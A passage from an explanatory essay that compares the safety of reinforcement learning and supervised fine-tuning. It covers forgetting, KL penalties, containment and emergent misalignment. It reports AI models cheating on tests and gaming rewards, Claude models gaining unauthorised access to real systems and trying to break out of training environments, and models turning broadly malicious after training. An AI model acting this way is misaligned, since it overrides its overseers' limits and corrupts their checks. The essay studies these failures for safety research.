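But engineers can sometimes design a system to keep its risk below a limit without estimating the risk. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load expected, and this margin also covers some mistakes in the engineer's theory. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and a calculation that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved. He thinks a good engineer would include them anyway, because the calculation could be wrong.

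In AI training, the equivalent is to cut the cluster off from the internet instead of estimating how often a model will try to misuse it, and to add monitors and an automatic pause as further barriers. If three barriers each fail at most once in 100 runs, and fail independently, all three fail together at most once in a million. But if a shared weakness disables all three once in 1,000 runs, the combined risk is about one in 1,000, however good each barrier is by itself. A capable model that looks for such weaknesses is harder to contain than nuclear waste. Singh also reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October, so it would be premature to say that OpenAI has met any strict limit in this way. Long doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply these engineering methods to advanced AI.

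Hansson also thinks a designer should start with inherently safe design, the first principle on his list, rather than with containment. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of enclosing it. For example, engineers prefer fireproof materials to flammable ones that someone has to keep cool. A developer who followed this principle would ask whether a less hazardous training method could do the job before working out how to contain RL. To answer, the developer would need a particular method in mind.

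## The view that "reinforcement learning" is too broad to compare

Herd wanted Leong to name the method he was comparing RL with. Another user who answered Leong, porby, thought "RL" was also too broad a term, because it covers procedures whose results differ enormously in how easy they are to predict. Some of those procedures, porby argued, barely differ from supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given outputs. porby therefore considered "avoid RL" an indirect way of asking for what people really want.

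### RL that copies supervised learning

porby's first point is that a developer could set up RL so that its gradients match those of supervised learning. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that a training step makes to the parameters. If two methods always have the same gradients and start from the same model, they end with the same model, so neither result can be safer than the other.

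For a single prompt, the two steps look like this:

SFT step = ∇ log π(y\*)

average RL step = Σ π(y) × R(y) × ∇ log π(y)

π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, y\* is the example answer, R(y) is the reward, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in the parameters that raises the probability of y fastest. The sum runs over all possible answers. If the reward is zero for every answer except y\*, only the y\* term is left. If the reward for y\* is also 1/π(y\*), that term equals the SFT step.

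In the prime-number example, the model starts by answering 13 a tenth of the time. A grader that gives 10 points for 13 and nothing for any other answer, including 11, produces the same average step as SFT on "13". Once the model answers 13 half the time, the grader has to give 2 points to keep matching SFT. Nobody has a reason to train a model this way, and porby says it only adds pointless steps. But someone who objects to RL as such would have to object to this run while accepting an SFT run with the same result.

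Some prediction training also resembles RL. porby mentions decision transformers, which learn from records of attempts labelled with their scores. They learn to predict what an attempt with a given score looks like, and the user then asks for a high score. The training is ordinary prediction, but it uses the same information as RL. porby suspected that this would keep a model's behaviour more varied than RL does, but admitted having no strong evidence.

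### How much room training leaves

porby would replace the question "is it RL?" with a question about how tightly training constrains the solution. Suppose a developer wants a two-legged robot to climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. In one version, the robot gets no reward until it has climbed the mountain. In the other, it gets a reward at every step, and a toe slightly out of place lowers the score. Both are RL, but the second is close to having the robot copy a recording of a good walk.

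If the first version worked, the robot might not walk. It could crawl, or exploit a bug in the physics simulator to launch itself across the world, and still get the full reward. The reward rules out very little, so the developer can't predict much about what the robot will do. Supervised learning usually constrains behavior more because the model has many examples to match.

But very sparse rewards hardly ever train anything. Suppose the climb takes 20 choices with two options each, and only one sequence reaches the top. A robot that chooses at random gets there about once in a million attempts, and it learns nothing from the rest because they all score zero. With a reward after each correct choice, it needs about two tries per choice, or 40 in total. If the climb takes 40 choices, the robot needs about a trillion attempts with the sparse reward, but only about 80 tries with a reward after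 each correct choice.

RL that works in practice gets structure from sources such as a detailed reward, the rules of a game or what the model already knows. porby concluded that the uncertainty RL adds is usually too small to justify banning it, and that developers should be careful about what they reward. In porby's opinion, RLHF mostly changes which of its existing abilities a language model uses. porby also warned against replacing RL carelessly, since the alternative might be worse in a way that is hard to notice.

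That conclusion is from May 2024, and the reassuring part of it weakens as models improve. A model that already solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts will receive rewards regularly, even if the grader looks only at the final answer. Steven Byrnes also wrote in the thread that future systems might get better at building their own models of the world, and could then find unexpected ways to solve hard problems without much help from a detailed reward.

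Offline RL gives a model less room to discover ways to cheat than online RL does. In online RL, the model learns from the results of its own attempts as it makes them, while in offline RL it learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts. If a coding agent learns offline from recordings of programmers who never edited a test to make it pass, it is never rewarded for doing so, whereas an online agent might try it and be rewarded. Offline RL can still teach cheating if the recordings contain it, but the developer can inspect them before training.

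Ryan Greenblatt, who also answered Leong, made a similar distinction. He was worried about RL that teaches strategies people wouldn't think of or understand, and about RL on outcomes that a model can fake and does fake reasonably often. He was much less worried about RL in which a person reads the whole attempt and rates it. He guessed that, without safety concerns, society would do too much of the worrying kinds and might do too little of the safer ones.

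Comparisons between broad categories can still be useful. Motorcycles are more dangerous than cars, although some motorcycles are slow and some cars are built for racing. The claim is about typical motorcycles, and people can check it by counting accidents. porby accepts a similar claim about RL, that it makes loosely constrained training easier to reach. Someone who says "RL is less safe than SFT" may mean that RL is less safe when each is run the way developers usually run it, which people could also check.

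### Whether model-based RL counts

The thread also showed how little people agree on what RL includes. porby had put "RL" in quotation marks when discussing systems that rely on powerful models of the world. Byrnes asked whether this meant that model-based RL, in which a system learns how its environment works and uses that to plan, wasn't really RL. His example was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and other games this way. He had always considered model-based RL a central kind of RL.

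John Wentworth took the opposite position, saying that either model-based RL isn't RL, or the definition is so broad that the term is basically useless. Some people do use it that broadly. The blogger nostalgebraist has called RL a way of stating a problem rather than a technique, and Byrnes pointed out that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook says RL might be considered to encompass all of AI.

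Byrnes defined RL more narrowly, as what a system does when its outputs can be better or worse, nobody knows even afterwards what any particular output should have been, and the system therefore has to explore. This includes MuZero but not the pretraining of language models. The lack of known right answers is also a reason to worry about RL as a category, because it makes the system's behaviour harder to predict. Byrnes could guess roughly how a base model would continue a web page, but not what a trained game-playing program would do in a difficult position. He thought powerful AI built on RL would need its own safety methods, but not that it was doomed to go wrong. He also expected new problems if developers used far more RL on language models than RLHF required, as they have since done with models such as R1.

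porby agreed that MuZero was RL, but thought the label said little about its risk. MuZero finds chess moves that nobody predicted, but it searches within the rules of a game, so it won't end up as a general intelligence with strong preferences about paperclips. Byrnes replied that a system could have enough structure to work and still enough freedom to surprise its designers. He mentioned human civilisation, since nobody could have looked at the design of the human brain and predicted nuclear weapons. porby didn't disagree. For porby, using a system safely requires knowing the scope of what it can search, which is different from knowing which strategy it will find.

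### Training with RL and then imitating the result

Another commenter pointed out that a developer could train a model with RL and then train a second model to imitate it, and asked why the imitator would be any safer.

After four rounds of RL, the coding agent was cheating in 86% of its attempts. If a developer records those attempts and uses SFT to train a new model on them, the new model also learns to cheat about 86% of the time. The examples tightly constrain the new model to behaviour that RL produced. The developer can remove cheats from the examples before running SFT, but only the ones that someone recognises. The new model takes no actions during its own training, but the original agent has already taken the actions it learns from.

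The same commenter doubted that the tightness of training was the right thing to measure in very capable systems. Training could constrain a computer chip simulator so tightly that only one solution remained, and the simulator could still run any program, including a dangerous one. Similarly, a future language model might be able to imitate an RL agent when a user asked. Tight training fixes how such a system responds to its inputs, but the inputs determine most of what it does. porby's test therefore works better for a robot that only walks than for a general-purpose model.

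### RL, SFT and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared typical RL with typical SFT, and also tested SFT that imitates an RL model. They measured catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new makes a model lose abilities it already had.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can in a simulator. For the language tasks, RL used GRPO, a policy gradient algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. SFT used the same prompts, with example answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They then tested the language models on unrelated abilities, including common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and programming, and tested the robot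 on opening and closing drawers.

Comparing one RL run with one SFT run wouldn't be fair, because a model may forget less only because it learned less. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. For each method they looked for the Pareto frontier, the runs that no other run could beat on the new task without forgetting more. They could then compare forgetting under the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

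RL models improved on the new task while their old abilities stayed nearly the same, whereas SFT models lost old abilities as they improved. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in old abilities. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old abilities at first but lost them quickly as accuracy on the new task got high. Repeating the chemistry SFT runs on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters produced the same trade-off.

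To find out why, the researchers built a toy task. A small network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and has to answer with any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. As with the primes, many ways of answering are fully correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothes, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. SFT with arbitrary labels like these again caused more forgetting than RL.

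They then gave SFT better labels. For each picture, they calculated which fully correct set of answer probabilities was closest in KL divergence to the network's existing probabilities, and drew the labels from that set. (In the prime-number example, this "oracle" would supply 11 and 13 in a ratio of five to one.) Networks trained by SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than those trained by RL. According to their proof, ideal RL would also reach this closest solution, but they caution that real neural networks don't fully meet the proof's conditions, which may be why the RL networks forgot more. The oracle works only because the toy task has ten possible answers, and nobody could build one for a task like essay writing, where the good answers can't all be listed.

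They also ran SFT on the outputs of a teacher network trained with RL. The student matched the teacher on both tasks, within noise. So in the toy task, the student was neither safer nor less safe than its teacher with respect to forgetting.

In all the toy runs, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). The distance the network's parameters had moved was a much worse predictor, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. In the language models, the fit with KL divergence was looser, with an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues put down to noise in their estimates.

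Another experiment on the chemistry task separated two parts of RL: training on the model's own answers and making the wrong ones less likely. It compared GRPO, which does both, with three other methods.

| Method | Source of answers | Pushes down wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
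| SFT | Other models | No | High |

The source of the answers made the difference. This supports porby's complaint, because 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers and so could be called either SFT or reinforcement learning. It gives less support to porby's own way of sorting methods, because SFT with one label per picture constrains the solution more tightly than a reward for any correct answer, yet it caused more forgetting. A tight constraint makes a model predictable only in the sense that it will match the examples, and the examples can be very different from what the model did before.

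The experiments also cover only part of what people call RL. The proof and all the main experiments use online policy gradient methods with right-or-wrong rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues say they didn't study online but off-policy RL algorithms and don't know whether the link between KL divergence and forgetting holds in the largest models.

### Replications and challenges

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. For SFT, they used answers from a larger Llama model. The table gives the change in accuracy on the target task and the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

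| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

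In three of the six rows, RL learned more than SFT and forgot less, so learning less can't explain its advantage there. In the two instruction rows, SFT learned considerably more, which may explain some of its forgetting.

Chen and colleagues also credit the use of the model's own answers, and they found that the amount of forgetting depends on when those answers are sampled. When they sampled answers once from the starting model, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them, the model still forgot a lot. When they sampled new answers at the start of every pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. So "SFT on the model's own answers" is also too broad a description to rank.

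They disagree with Shenfeld and colleagues about KL divergence, because it did not always track forgetting in their own experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) conflicts with Shenfeld and colleagues more sharply. Its RL model kept more of its earlier ability than its SFT model did, even though the RL model had moved further from the start in KL divergence. The paper proposes an explanation based on circuits, the parts of a network that do a particular job. SFT concentrated the new behaviour in a circuit of about 265 attention heads (components that move information between tokens), while RL spread it over about 295. At low levels of training on the new task, though, the two methods were comparable.

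*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the effects of SFT also depend on the teacher, the model that produces the training examples. The teacher was a Qwen model, and SFT caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, which was presumably more like the teacher. The Qwen model trained with SFT even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training task.

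*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* raised a more basic challenge in November 2026, arguing in its subtitle that SFT forgets far less than people think. It objects that some earlier studies used one fixed recipe for SFT, or chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the new task. It cites Lin and colleagues, who found that smaller learning rates reduced the damage from SFT while new-task performance stayed comparable. Chen and colleagues had tried a smaller rate and found that the model forgot less but never caught up on the new task, even with more training. Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings, but their language-model runs with SFT used no learning rate below 0.00001. If SFT does better below that, they have overstated the difference between SFT and RL. It is fairly well established that SFT with common settings forgets more than RL, but it is less clear how much of the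 difference would remain after careful tuning.

Forgetting is also different from misalignment. A model can keep all its knowledge of chemistry and programming and still learn to cheat, and if the starting model already had a harmful habit, forgetting it would be an improvement. The two overlap when a model forgets to refuse dangerous requests, so Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their tasks. But the losses in the table are averages over all the tasks, so they don't show how much each method reduced safety. These experiments can't establish whether RL is less safe, and experiments on misalignment itself have to be judged separately.

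### Pausing some RL environments

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that the company then paused higher-risk RL environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. (An RL environment consists of the task, the tools and the grader.) The pause did not cover the rest of its RL. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also paused some model work over safety concerns.

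During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to catch models that try to break out of an environment, and designed it so that training wouldn't reward them for evading it. Most RL had resumed by the end of August. Some high-risk environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until there was a better version of the classifier.

This pause concerned what a model might do during training. Anthropic had already sorted its environments by what they might teach. In April, it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could hack. It put those back only after they were fixed. In February, it had discarded three days of an RL run after the model began gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In Anthropic's experience, environments that allow cheating, or that can't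 be solved without it, cause a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour, and it has trained a model on 80 hackable environments to test this.

Anthropic could not have used the claim that "RL is dangerous" to decide which environments to pause. But distinguishing between environments only helps if the developer can do it correctly. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring, it was also producing environments faster than it could check them. A rule against all RL would be cruder and would mean giving up much more, but nobody could break it by misjudging an environment.

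Less RL would not always have been safer, either. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic found no single cause in its training for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it is acting on the real internet. Anthropic saw such reasoning during RL, but the rate didn't rise as training went on. Expanding the RL mix with more environments meant to teach aligned behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

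## What must be held equal

Two people can compare the same two methods, describe both in full, and still disagree about which is safer. The resulting models usually differ in several ways at once. One may be more capable than the other, do more useful work or cost more to train, and any of these can change its risk. Anyone comparing the methods therefore has to hold something equal, and which method comes out safer can depend on what they choose.

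### Equal capability and equal usefulness

Leong asks for a comparison between equally capable models. A researcher who wants to know what RL does to a model's habits needs this comparison, and so does a regulator who has already limited how capable models may be.

A developer wants to know which training method produces a model that gets their work done at the lowest risk. That comparison holds usefulness equal, where usefulness is how much valuable work a system does in practice. A model can be capable without being useful. For example, a base model may be able to fix a bug but respond to a bug report by writing another bug report.

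Greenblatt replied to Leong that a developer who avoids RL may need a "smarter" model to do the same work. He thought a large part of the danger is proportional to how smart the model is, so the extra capability could add more risk than avoiding RL removes. For example, he thought a proposal to get useful work from models that only predict text, by carefully choosing the text they continue, would require a dramatically smarter model than normal use of RL, if it worked at all.

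Suppose a system's risk score is the capability of its underlying model multiplied by a factor for the training method, 1.5 for heavy RL and 1.0 for light RL. (All these numbers are invented.)

| What is equal | Capability with heavy RL | Capability with light RL | Risk with heavy RL | Risk with light RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Usefulness, if light RL needs 140 | 100 | 140 | 150 | 140 |
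| Usefulness, if light RL needs 160 | 100 | 160 | 150 | 160 |

Light RL is much safer at equal capability. At equal usefulness, it is slightly safer if it needs a capability of 140 to be as useful, and riskier if it needs 160. The two methods are equally safe at 150, where the ratio of their capabilities equals the ratio of their method factors.

The result also depends on how fast risk grows with capability. If risk grew with the square of capability, light RL would lose its advantage once it needed a capability of about 122, and would be the riskier choice at 140. Nobody has measured these quantities for real systems, and Greenblatt didn't estimate how much smarter the model would have to be. RL on hard problems also complicates the comparison, because it can raise a model's capability as well as make more of it usable.

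A limit on capability could even favour heavy RL. If regulators capped the underlying model at 120, only the heavy-RL system in the example could do the work.

### Which parts of RL a developer can give up

So far, the example assumes that a developer can avoid all the risk RL adds. Greenblatt pointed out that some of that risk comes from traits a useful agent needs: it has to be competent at taking actions and know something about its own abilities. These traits make an agent more dangerous, but an agent without them is less useful, so an equally useful agent trained without RL would have to acquire them another way. Someone would also still have to specify what useful behaviour is. Greenblatt allowed that specifying it another way, such as in a prompt, might be safer or easier to interpret.

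Suppose such traits account for 0.2 of the extra 0.5 in the factor for heavy RL. If the developer uses SFT to teach them to the light-RL model, that model's factor rises to 1.2. At a capability of 140, its score is then 168, worse than the 150 for heavy RL.

Greenblatt therefore thought the total amount of RL mattered less than the amount that is particularly dangerous and adds little usefulness. If a developer dropped only the kinds of RL that worried him, such as RL that rewards results the model can fake, the factor might fall to 1.2 while the capability needed rose only to 110. The score would be 132, lower than with heavy RL or with light RL plus SFT.

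He called the lost usefulness a tax, and the developer has to decide whether to accept it when that means giving up a smarter model. He expected that AI far beyond human ability would eventually need RL that teaches strategies people struggle to understand, but that people could get almost everything they want done without such AI. He also thought that a lot of RL based on careful human ratings of how a model works could make AI useful before it becomes much smarter, though this might take a great deal of skilled human labour.

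### Adding RL later

Leong had raised another problem when he posted his question. A developer who reaches a given level of capability without RL has probably built a stronger underlying model, and someone else can then add RL to it. He thought some people would always want to do that.

If someone applies heavy RL to the model with a capability of 140, its score rises from 140 to 210, even if its capability stays the same. If the probability of this is p, the expected score is 140 + 70p, which exceeds the original heavy-RL system's 150 when p is greater than one in seven. The comparison therefore depends on the developer's control over the model. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone with enough computing power can train the model further, but if the developer keeps them secure, the main question is what the developer itself will do later.

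Leong thought his question was still worth asking, because governance might make it possible to accept less powerful systems. The developer could then stop at a capability of 100 with light RL and a score of 100. Heavy RL would later bring that model to 150, which is no worse than using heavy RL from the start.

RL could also reduce the incentive to build stronger underlying models. A commenter in the debate about open-ended RL thought the o-series, OpenAI's models trained with RL to reason, was making the company less eager to develop GPT-5, and approved of this. OpenAI still released GPT-5 in August 2025.

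### Equal compute

Holding compute equal shows what risk comes with a given training budget. Greenblatt set aside the cost of training smarter models, but a developer has to consider it. A developer that can't afford to train a model with a capability of 140 can't use the light-RL system in the example.

With equal compute, a model may learn very different amounts from different training methods. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from one step of pretraining, which is the information needed to specify one token from a vocabulary like GPT-4's. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure is about 11 bits. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. So a model could learn up to 80,000 bits from 5,000 tokens of text, but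 at most one bit from a 5,000-token attempt at a mathematics problem.

These are upper limits, and one bit about whether a program works may be more useful to a developer than thousands about the wording of a web page. But if an RL model causes less harm than an SFT model that used the same compute, it may have learned less. The developer also has to decide whether to count the compute used to run the model. A model that writes out long reasoning before each answer can take little compute to train but a lot to run.

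### Equal distance from the starting model

Another option is to compare methods at the same KL divergence from the starting model. This measures how much benefit or harm each method produces for a given change in the model's output probabilities. It seems a natural basis for a safety comparison, since developers already use KL divergence to limit how much RL changes the model.

They usually do this with a penalty. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the developer trains the model to maximise

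average reward − β × D(trained model‖reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the algorithm often estimates the penalty one token at a time, as β times the difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities for that token. If the trained model gave a token a probability of 60% and the reference model gave it 20%, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. With β at 0.1, the token costs 0.11 of reward.

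*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best possible model under such a penalty. When the reference is the starting model, each answer's new probability is proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

In the prime-number example, the model started at 50% for 11, 10% for 13 and 40% for the wrong answer, 15. With a reward of 1 for a prime and β at 0.5, the best model gives them about 76%, 15% and 8%. The primes keep their ratio of five to one, and some of the wrong answer survives because removing it entirely would raise the KL penalty by more than it would raise the reward. The penalty preserves the starting model's tendencies, good or bad.

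KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing different methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. This setup made it possible to see when a higher score from a smaller model stopped meaning a better answer. The paper compared RL with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

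The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural), and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to start making them worse. At equal KL divergence, RL could therefore look less prone to exploiting the reward model because it had optimised less. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the results were much more alike, and RL reached a higher peak in true quality. They advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised, and add that a small, targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

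Matching on KL divergence can also hide a real advantage. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL with SFT at equal performance on the new task, part of RL's advantage was that it kept the model closer to its starting point. If they had held KL divergence equal in their toy task, the two methods would have forgotten about the same amount. Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and losses on other tasks, so KL divergence accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in those losses.

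The same KL divergence can also carry different risks with different reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that true reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL budget or of ln M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. Beyond ln M, a larger budget mostly lets the model exploit mistakes in the reward. If we ignore constant factors, this limit is about 9.2 nats for 10,000 comparisons and only 12.6 for 300,000. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, but these used best-of-n and a related way of reweighting answers rather than RL training.

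Some developers have stopped using the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an RL system for reasoning models, drops it on the grounds that such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other projects that left it out, and two that kept it and still reported substantial gains. The Skywork-OR1 project found that the penalty kept its model so close to the reference model that its mathematics scores stopped improving.

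*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a more recent copy of the model being trained. After the first replacement, a low KL divergence from the reference no longer means the model is close to where it started. Developers who report a KL divergence therefore have to say which model they measured it from.

### Why staying close may not keep a model safe

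*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a small KL divergence from a reference model doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour when that model only predicts what trusted people would do. If this is right, developers using such a reference model shouldn't allow a method just because it stays within a KL limit. The final version of the paper was published in 2025 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

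An RL agent can be close to a model of a person without being close to the person, partly because the model's predictions are never perfect. Suppose a trusted employee never leaks a password, a model of the employee assigns a 1% chance to a leak, and an RL agent leaks the password 5% of the time. The agent's KL divergence from the model is only 0.04 nats, and the employee's is 0.01. But the agent's divergence from the employee is infinite, because the agent sometimes leaks the password and the employee never does.

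Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an idealised predictor that watches trusted people act and considers every pattern of behaviour a computer program could produce, giving more weight to shorter programs. An RL agent tries to maximise its reward subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from this predictor. The theorem matters for safety if nearly maximal reward is bad, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward system. They treat this as plausible for advanced agents but don't prove it.

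Suppose something happens for the first time. One of the predictor's hypotheses is that the people will go on behaving decently. Another is that they behave decently until this event and then do whatever maximises the reward. Both fit all the predictor's past data. The second needs a longer program, which has to describe the event, the reward and how high to aim, and each extra bit halves its weight. If the addition takes 20 bits, the predictor still gives the switch a probability of about one in a million. The total KL divergence for an agent that switches is then at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, however long it pursues the reward afterwards.

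The limit on this penalty doesn't depend on how well the people behaved. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

Real language models are not ideal predictors, so the researchers also ran an experiment. An RL agent played a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral, a language model, played the student and also served as the reference for the agent's KL divergence. Another program rewarded the agent with a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the student's replies were. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. They had first tried an ordinary penalty, but it was either too weak to restrain the agent once the agent found a good strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing.

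The agent learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher usually gets an empty reply, which counts as neutral and scores 0.5. The agent used most of its budget early on to start this pattern and needed very little to continue it. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing, which let it fit in more empty replies. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and chose which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

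| Comparison | Which is better | Which is more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats v. base model | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10 nats v. base model | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

Completely adopting a pattern that makes up one conversation in 22,000 takes about 10 nats, since e^10 is about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They infer that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data, although it was within 10 nats of the model trained on their text.

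Doubling the length of the conversations without changing the total KL budget halved the average KL divergence per token. The agent with a budget of 10 nats stayed silent about as often as before, and the agent with 20 nats stayed silent more often. Two methods with the same divergence per token can therefore behave very differently if one produces longer outputs.

The experiment is small and the failure is mild. It had three runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, one of which the researchers discarded because its agent had earned much less reward. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly confirm the theorem. It also has no equally useful SFT agent, so it is evidence that a KL limit can fail, but doesn't show that RL is less safe than SFT.

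Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reach a more reassuring result for RL on tasks with checkable answers. They prove that the best model under a KL penalty is exactly as safe as its starting model if success at the task and safety are statistically independent. In their tests, Qwen models trained with RL on mathematics or code stayed as safe or became safer on five sets of harmful prompts. The proof depends largely on the independence assumption, which would not hold in the teacher experiment, because the behaviour that earned the reward also made the teacher worse. Cho and colleagues also give a limit on the change in safety when the assumption fails, but this limit allows any change once the KL divergence exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

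A KL penalty can also miss what matters in a long plan. In the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one person argued that the penalty mainly keeps sentences looking natural, so a model could still write well-formed paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking. The original poster thought developers should want small changes in outcomes, but KL divergence measures changes in the probabilities of actions.

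Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model rather than replacing KL divergence with another measure. Total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities, would be worse, because an agent limited by it would increase the probability only of actions that maximise its reward. Their reference model would give an action no more probability than any of its credible hypotheses about the trusted person does, and would ask for help when those hypotheses disagree. If the true hypothesis is among them, an agent that stays close to this model also stays close to the person's behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this model.

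Even a perfect version could make a system less useful. In a LessWrong discussion that shares the paper's title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Cohen and colleagues concede that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit what superhuman intelligence achieves. To get the same usefulness, a developer might have to start from a more capable model, which Greenblatt thought avoiding RL might also require.

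## Whether the ranking survives a change of harm, environment or starting model

Once a developer has decided what to hold equal, an experiment can show which of two training methods is safer for a particular starting model, particular training tasks and one kind of harm. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the result often wouldn't hold for a developer who has a different model or is worried about a different kind of harm, although only a few of them compare RL with SFT directly.

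### Starting with or without safety training

Wang and colleagues used both methods to teach OpenAI models to give bad advice, then looked for emergent misalignment. For SFT, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They also had it write secure and insecure code. Then they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

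An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward humans or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers produced none. After SFT on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o's ideas for making money quickly included robbing a bank.

For RL, Wang and colleagues started with o3-mini, a reasoning model. A second model graded its answers, rewarding inaccurate ones in some runs and accurate ones in others. Rewarding inaccurate answers also produced broad misalignment, although o3-mini was never shown an example of bad advice. The researchers suggest that the model may already contain a representation of malicious behaviour, which even a weak signal can bring out.

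They repeated both experiments with "helpful-only" versions of the models, which OpenAI had trained without teaching them to refuse harmful requests.

| Training | Safety-trained start | Helpful-only start |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on wrong answers (GPT-4o) | Broad misalignment | About as much |
| RL that rewards wrong answers (o3-mini) | Broad misalignment | Substantially more |

Earlier safety training therefore gave some protection under RL but made no meaningful difference under SFT. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the starting model's behaviour matters more when a model learns from its own answers. As an invented example, suppose a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and a helpful-only model gives one in ten. In 100 attempts, the first model has about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful answer for the grader to reward, while the second is almost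 certain to produce several. SFT trains both models on the same 6,000 bad answers, however rarely they would produce such answers themselves.

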